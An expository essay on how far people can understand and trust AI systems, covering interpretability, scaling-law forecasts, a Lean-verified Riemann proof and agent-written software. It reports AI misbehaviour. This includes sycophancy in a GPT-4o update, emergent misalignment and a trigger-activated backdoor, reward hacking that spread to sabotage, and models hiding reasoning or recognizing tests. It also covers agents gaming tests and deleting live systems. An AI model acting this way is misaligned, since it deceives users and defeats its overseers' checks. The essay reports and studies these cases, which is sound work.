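Interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behavior from its internal workings. Neurons, a network's basic units, are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore built a substitute for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute approximately reproduces the model's activity using 30 million "features," many of which respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

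Because the substitute model is imperfect, the researchers tested their explanations on the real one. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas," which helped produce "Austin." They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento." A model that had only memorized the answer would not have responded this way.

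They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59, and found that it uses two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, whereas training shaped its own method directly, with no description to copy. So a model's account of its reasoning is weak evidence of what it did, even when the answer is right and the account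 is plausible.

The last-digit features were also active in text that contained no explicit arithmetic. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The model was apparently adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9," the predicted year changed to 1998, as their explanation implied.

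Such work can also explain some failures. Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch this circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the circuit may still switch off, and the model then makes up an answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess.

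Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into how the model handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. They warned that their method was very likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing alarming in a model would be only modestly reassuring.

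Another approach gives up some of this detail. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to the character a model is playing. One pattern indicates how closely a model is keeping to its usual role of helpful assistant. Movement away from that role predicted harmful or uncharacteristic behavior, and holding the activity within a fixed range made the models steadier. The researchers could therefore predict and change some behavior without tracing how the model arrived at any particular answer. However, they studied models with public weights rather than the leading commercial ones.

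In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) still described such systems as intellect that people don't fully understand. OpenAI had relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to The AI Downside, Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

### Predicting a number

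Laboratories can predict one thing about a new model quite well without understanding it, which is its average loss on text it has not seen. CoRecursive, a podcast about programming, recounts the finding of Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of weights. For computing power C, the law has the form

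loss = (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, close to the 2020 estimate, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 0.89. Starting from a loss of 1, three such increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity, the average loss per token, for 13 models on internal company code that they had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37, 40 and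 47 percent, respectively.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate.

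In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues for a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it had in reserve. This fits the flat part of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss had changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so the ratio of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

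If gw is right, OpenAI changed its training recipe, and the scaling laws did not fail, because they describe what happens when a laboratory puts more resources into a fixed recipe. This seriously limits their use for forecasting next year's models, since laboratories are always trying to change the recipe. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

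A correct forecast of the loss would still not tell us what the model can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Two models with the same loss can also have very different abilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

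Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point when he published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. This may be why the curves of two broader capability indices did not bend when OpenAI's loss curve did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

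A laboratory could also make the loss misleading on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a poor loss because it would predict ordinary English badly. They also list weaknesses that Pachocki himself names, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

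### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

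OpenAI's automatic tests of the update, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, had generally produced good results. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by a comparison of their reactions with those of users on the old version. But some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

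OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured it. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and it chose to rely on the results.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

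In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles a gap between parts, because people at OpenAI understood the purpose of each change but nobody foresaw their combined effect.

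Comparing users' reactions was a poor check on this fault. The comparison relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the behavior that the new signal had encouraged counted in the update's favor.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator thought the system prompt might have caused the flattery. He compared what he said were the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and pointed to differences that could explain it. OpenAI's account is more likely to be right because the company can see the training, but the company says only that each change "may have played a part." Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it."

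OpenAI could withdraw the update without understanding the weights because it had kept a version that people already knew was acceptable. It then added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to its testers' impressions and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to block releases over behavior problems even when the metrics looked good. These measures should catch another flattering model, but OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real use would keep revealing subtler problems.

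### Insecure code and a bad character

The sycophantic update changed roughly the kind of behavior its reward signals concerned. But Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow task could change its behavior on unrelated subjects.

Researchers gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They classed about 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice to people who were bored, and admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.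 On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 percent.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the misalignment, so further training on code in general was not the cause. The misalignment also practically disappeared when the assistant in the training examples wrote the same insecure code for a user who had requested it for a computer security class. Since the code was the same, the misalignment apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

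Before publishing, the researchers asked other specialists to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the specialists rated the actual results highly surprising. People who understood the training program, the 6,000 examples and the learning rule could not predict what the three would produce together.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later explained part of this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the internal activity of models before and after such training and found that a feature they called a "toxic persona" influenced the misaligned behavior most. Pretraining text contains many villains, so a model learns to write in their voices. Training it to sabotage users' code apparently makes it more inclined to play such a character in other contexts too. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would be misaligned. Training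 on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

The same problem can arise in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and tried to sabotage the researchers' code. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

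As another remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the bad behavior no longer spread to other tasks. This fits the result with the computer security class, since a model that cheats when its instructions permit it is not playing a villain.

Since the first result, researchers have learned to predict the spread in some cases, explain it in terms of characters, and prevent it with a sentence in the instructions. The explanation is still too coarse to help much in understanding why the model gave a misaligned answer to one question and a normal answer to the next.

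### Good averages and rare failures

Language models are useful and often dependable on tasks that people have measured. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that they were a rapidly growing part of the economy and could carry out research projects. According to The AI Downside, OpenAI reported the same day that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Businesses would be unlikely to delegate so much work to systems that usually failed.

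A model with a high average score can still fail often, though. In AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview about how METR measures models, David Rein of METR discusses the "50% time horizon" of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long. METR put its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Newer models do much better, but the gap between the two horizons shows how much a claim about ability depends on the success rate someone needs.

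By the 3/n rule, 300,000 independent test conversations without a serious failure support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If 500 million users each have one conversation a week, that rate still allows up to 5,000 serious failures a week. That many failures might be acceptable for bad jokes, but not for advice to people in danger.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the two episodes show different ways that assumption can fail. The flattery was common enough for a small test to expose, if anyone had decided to measure it. Betley and colleagues made a version of their model that was misaligned only when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. Testers who didn't know about the marker could have tested the model for months without finding the misalignment.

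Alignment is becoming harder to test because recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests from other tasks, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well in a test it recognizes may not behave the same way in real use. In its review of Anthropic's risk assessment, METR doubted that the assessment's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

Engineers can test an opaque radio amplifier across its whole frequency band, but a general-purpose language model accepts any text, and users keep finding new things to ask it. An organization can still come closer to the radio engineers' position by giving the model a narrow task, or by using it where something other than the model can check each answer.

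## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with the company's model Claude. No one, including Alpöge, had read the proof in full when he released it, but a computer checked every step. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, but experts certified this proof within about a day.

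The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. They thin out as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum works only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. If he was right, the formula's error for a number x is at most about √x × ln x / 25, except when x is small. For one million, this limit is about 550.

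Testing could not have settled the question. The formula gives too many primes in every case anyone has computed, including one million, but in 1914 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that it gives too few for some larger numbers.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so it can have at most ten points where the zero repeats ten times, as it does for (x − 3)¹⁰ at 3. Derivatives reveal repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method was hard to apply to them.

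Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. Claude then proposed replacing repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts," which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved.

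An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the finished argument. The hard part, which uses the theta lifts, limits how large certain weighted sums over primes can get. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push such a sum past its limit, so there are none. The zeros the hypothesis concerns are mirrored across the line where the real part is ½, so none of them lie below ½ either.

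A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish anything so unreadable, so he released only a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version had 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

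### How Lean checks a proof that nobody has read

Lean breaks a proof into very small steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules of logic. For example, from "every even number above 2 is composite" and "10 is an even number above 2," the rules allow "10 is composite." The kernel would reject any step in the 17 million lines that broke the rules, regardless of what the step was for or who wrote it.

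Someone who trusts the kernel can therefore skip almost all of the proof. People still have to examine the theorem statement, the definitions and axioms it depends on, and the checker.

Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An AI system that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis could add it as an axiom, and the "proof" would take one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes this trick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One of these treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.

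The checker is harder to vouch for, because a bug in it could let a false proof through. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. Still, Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several separately written checkers, a form of differential testing. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

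Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran Alpöge's files through Lean's kernel and then through nanoda, an independent checker. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it could not handle one kind of definition in it. The current version accepted everything in just over three minutes on Sutherland's machine.

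On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their checkers read an exported list of the proof's steps rather than the original files, so malicious code hidden in those files could not have interfered with the check.

A proof written for people fared worse. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same problem without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Masullo himself considered it far from ready.

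### What people still have to read

A checker can establish that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To spot the error, a reader has to know that ℕ includes 0 in Lean and that Fermat's theorem is about positive integers.

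People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove. If someone excluded 0 but also restricted n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept Fermat's 17th-century argument, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is also short, at two lines of Lean. It requires every complex number s at which zeta is zero, apart from 1 and the negative even numbers, to have real part ½, which Lean writes as `s.re = 1 / 2`. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one condition at a time to show what goes wrong. Without the condition about negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample.

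The condition about 1 is there because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where zeta has none. The first version of the statement omitted the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. This definition of zeta happens to give about −0.977 at 1, so the condition makes no difference.

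This statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts review; Alpöge and Claude did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described their work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. After the release, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. So people had settled what the hypothesis meant before there was a proof to defend. Alpöge's files also prove a generalized hypothesis about related functions. Its formal statements came with the release, so fewer people had examined them beforehand, but they add only about a dozen lines.

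Other AI-written proofs have been harder to check against their claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a Lean version of another proof that used m + 5 derivatives in an estimate where the written proof used m + 4. It also cites a proof by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation from ordinary language into Lean is faithful. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check this for only a few lines, because Alpöge had published no written argument that the Lean code had to match.

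### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Few mathematicians doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow from it. Anyone can now use those consequences without reading the proof. But mathematicians also wanted a proof because they expected it to contain new ideas or connect distant subjects, and they can't learn those ideas or connections from it unless somebody understands it.

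Volunteers began by trying to shorten the files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that deleting unused code could shorten them by only about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. But the volunteers learned that the final argument takes up just 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest develops the mathematics that argument needs, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

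On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has about 300,000, with explanations and a guide for readers. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, whereas the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

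Sernau's team could safely rewrite millions of lines in five days because the kernel would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem. Rewriting most software that quickly would be reckless. The IRS spent years converting a far smaller program and still could not be sure the new version handled every rare case. Machine checking lets people change a proof safely without fully understanding it, as long as the theorem's statement stays the same. Adapting the proof to a different problem is harder, because someone has to see which of its ideas would carry over.

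Explanations are coming more slowly. By November 22, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It works through the simplest case in full and shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality. But it derives that inequality from 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove, so readers still have to rely on the Lean version for the hardest part. Two days later, Williams wrote that the proof's length and rough state made it impossible to say whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere.

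### Two earlier proofs

Mathematicians had argued about unreadable proofs before, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. The theorem holds that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to confirm that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colors, so no such map exists. The computation took over a thousand hours, and nobody could check it by hand.

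In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning a mathematician can go through it and be convinced. He said that anyone who accepted the four-color theorem was relying partly on a computer run, which he considered a kind of experiment, and was changing what "proof" means. Georges Gonthier later produced a machine-checked version of the proof, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) lists the theorem among those that have been formalized. The machine check greatly reduced the risk of a programming error, but it didn't answer Tymoczko's objection, because people still have to trust a machine.

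Tymoczko's objection applies even more strongly to Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians understood Appel and Haken's strategy from the start and left only individual cases to the computer, whereas they accepted the Riemann proof before anyone had explained most of its argument. But the alternative to trusting a machine is trusting human readers, who can also make mistakes when a proof is very long.

The classification of finite simple groups is an example. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved this in hundreds of articles totaling more than 10,000 pages, and hardly anyone could have known the whole argument.

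Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. He believed that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with a class called the quasithin groups, but Mason never finished or published his manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied the missing case only in 2004, in more than a thousand pages. The proof had seemed complete because the group's members assumed that someone else had finished this part. A proof checker would have exposed the omission immediately.

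In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. When Buzzard wrote about it on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. If the code had defined one sporadic group wrongly, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could have proved the list complete. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad. If one of the "families" accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove but would not classify the groups.

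## Software written and maintained by AI agents

Some companies now ship software that nobody has read. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without reading it because a computer had checked every step against a two-line statement, but these companies have no such proof that their software is correct, and often no complete statement of what it should do. They rely on tests, automatic rules and AI agents, which are models that write, run and correct code with little supervision.

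### OpenAI's million lines

In August 2025 a team at OpenAI set out to build a product for internal use with Codex, the company's coding agent, writing every line, including the tests and documentation. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users. The team grew from three engineers to seven and estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

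The engineers decide what to build, describe each task in words and set conditions that the result must meet. Codex writes the change, tests it in a separate copy of the product and asks other agents to review it. It repeats these steps until the reviewers have no more objections. People may review a change but don't have to. The agents often add finished changes to the main code themselves, and they consult a person only when a decision requires judgment.

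The team put much of its effort into rules that software can enforce. Each area of the product has the same six layers of code, from data types to the screens that users see, and layers may depend on one another in only one direction. A program rejects any change that breaks this rule. The rule is meant to let whoever works on one part ignore most of the others. Chip designers restrict how units interact for the same reason.

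The engineers also had to write down things they would normally keep in their heads. Codex can use only what it can read while it works, which excludes decisions people reached in a chat thread. The engineers' first attempt, one long instruction file, went out of date and took up space that Codex needed for the task. They replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and records of past decisions.

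Codex copied bad patterns in the code along with good ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. Later they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for and fix violations. Lopopolo says the approach has worked well so far, but the team doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over the years. He gives no failure rate in his post, and OpenAI's own staff are probably more forgiving users than paying customers. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the project, argues that tests and rules should direct people's attention to where it matters most, because they can capture only part of what experienced developers know.

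### StrongDM's software factory

The three-person AI team at StrongDM prohibited people from writing or reviewing code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team was building software that manages who may use which services in a company, so a mistake could give someone access they shouldn't have.

The team soon found that agents took shortcuts to pass its tests. Suppose a program must decide who may open a file, and the only test checks that Ana, an accountant, can open the payroll file. An agent can pass the test like this:

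```
def may_open(user, file):
    return True
```

Ana can now open the payroll file, but so can everyone else. An agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match faulty code.

The team therefore describes what it wants in "scenarios," stories of what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them where the agents writing the code can't see them. Simulated users act out the scenarios many times, and a model judges the results. The team calls the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user "satisfaction."

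The simulated users need services to log in to, so agents built imitations of Slack, Google Docs, the login service Okta and others. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit in October 2025, when the team already had half a dozen imitations. The agents built them mainly from each service's public documentation. The team then required them to work with the official software that outside programmers use to connect to the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations, including failures too dangerous to try on a live service.

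A good score shows that the software works with the imitations. If the real Slack behaves differently in some rare case, the software could pass every scenario and still fail for a customer. Testing the imitations against the official connection software reduces this risk, because other people wrote that software. The judge is also a model, and it can be wrong about what would satisfy a user.

McCarthy does not report how often the software fails in customers' use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that a team building security software has treated human review as an obstacle rather than a safeguard, and that regulators are not prepared for how this changes who is responsible. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, and Willison finds the approach much less interesting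 if it really costs $20,000 a month per engineer.

### Twill and Claude Code

Twill, a small company that runs a hiring marketplace, outgrew the ready-made tools it started with and rebuilt its product with two engineers and agents that write most of the code (Cate, 2026, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*). The follow-up, *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026), reports that changes per month rose 24-fold over six months. The share of changes that added features fell from 66 to 16 percent, so their number rose only about sixfold. The share that added tests and other safeguards rose from 12 to 36 percent, so their number rose about 72-fold.

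Twill's written instructions required tests for every change from the first day, but the agents complied reliably only after the company made test coverage a condition for accepting a change. The tests could still be poor, so Twill now also requires the agents to use mutation testing, in which a tool plants small errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them. Database changes get extra attention and human review.

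Twill counts the faults serious enough to need an extra release the same day. There were about ten in August 2026 (half of them in the week of the launch), one in September, and one in the first days of October. Cate credits the decline partly to the added safeguards. But faults usually become rarer in the weeks after a launch, and the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Cate also expects that the system would need rethinking if even one or two more developers joined.

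Much larger companies are moving in the same direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that between April and June 2026 a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team behind the tool says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. As with the telephone network, this is remarkable only if there are parts that nobody on the team understands.

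In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Such reviews may miss errors because the reviewer can have the same weaknesses as the writer. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes. These figures need independent confirmation because CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if managers worry about review.

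### Three failures

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that shows customers what they are spending. Kiro deleted the environment it was working on and recreated it. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this caused a 13-hour outage in parts of mainland China. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

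Amazon blames the permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. It has since required a second person's review for access to live systems. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, similarly blames the engineer who lets a tool act unchecked. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't fully explain the outage. Kiro made the change in a drastic way, and the permissions let it do so without approval. If either had been different, the system would probably have stayed up.

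The AI's part was smaller in a series of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents in a week and, citing the Financial Times, linked them to the company's use of AI. Amazon replied that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon has an interest in defending its tools, but the Financial Times corrected some of its own initial claims.

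In a third case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when he realized it had begun destroying the live site. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the agent also destroyed a database with years of course material.

In all three cases, an agent's actions or advice caused the harm, not a hidden fault in code that nobody had read. The cases are good reasons to limit what agents can delete, but they provide little evidence about how reliable unread code is. That code may be failing too, since its faults would look like ordinary bugs from the outside.

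### Cognitive debt

Unread code may do more harm when somebody has to change it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw this in an entrepreneurship course where student teams were building software quickly. In the seventh or eighth week, one team found it could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the program were supposed to work together.

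Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that messy code will cause later. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, distinguishes it from two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the loss of the shared understanding that Naur called a program's theory. Intent debt is the lack of any written record of the software's goals and the reasons for its design. The students had both, because they had also failed to write down their reasons.

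The plans and decision records in OpenAI's project should keep intent debt low, and agents can read them as needed. But they don't reduce the engineers' cognitive debt unless the engineers read them too. Storey warns against having AI write the explanations as well as the code, because a team can then appear to understand its software when it doesn't. She recommends sessions in which developers explain code they did not write.

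One student team is weak evidence that AI causes the problem. Student projects got into trouble before AI, and Storey does not compare this team with one that worked without AI. She also accepts that no developer ever understood a whole system. She thinks AI has made understanding disappear faster and its loss harder to notice.

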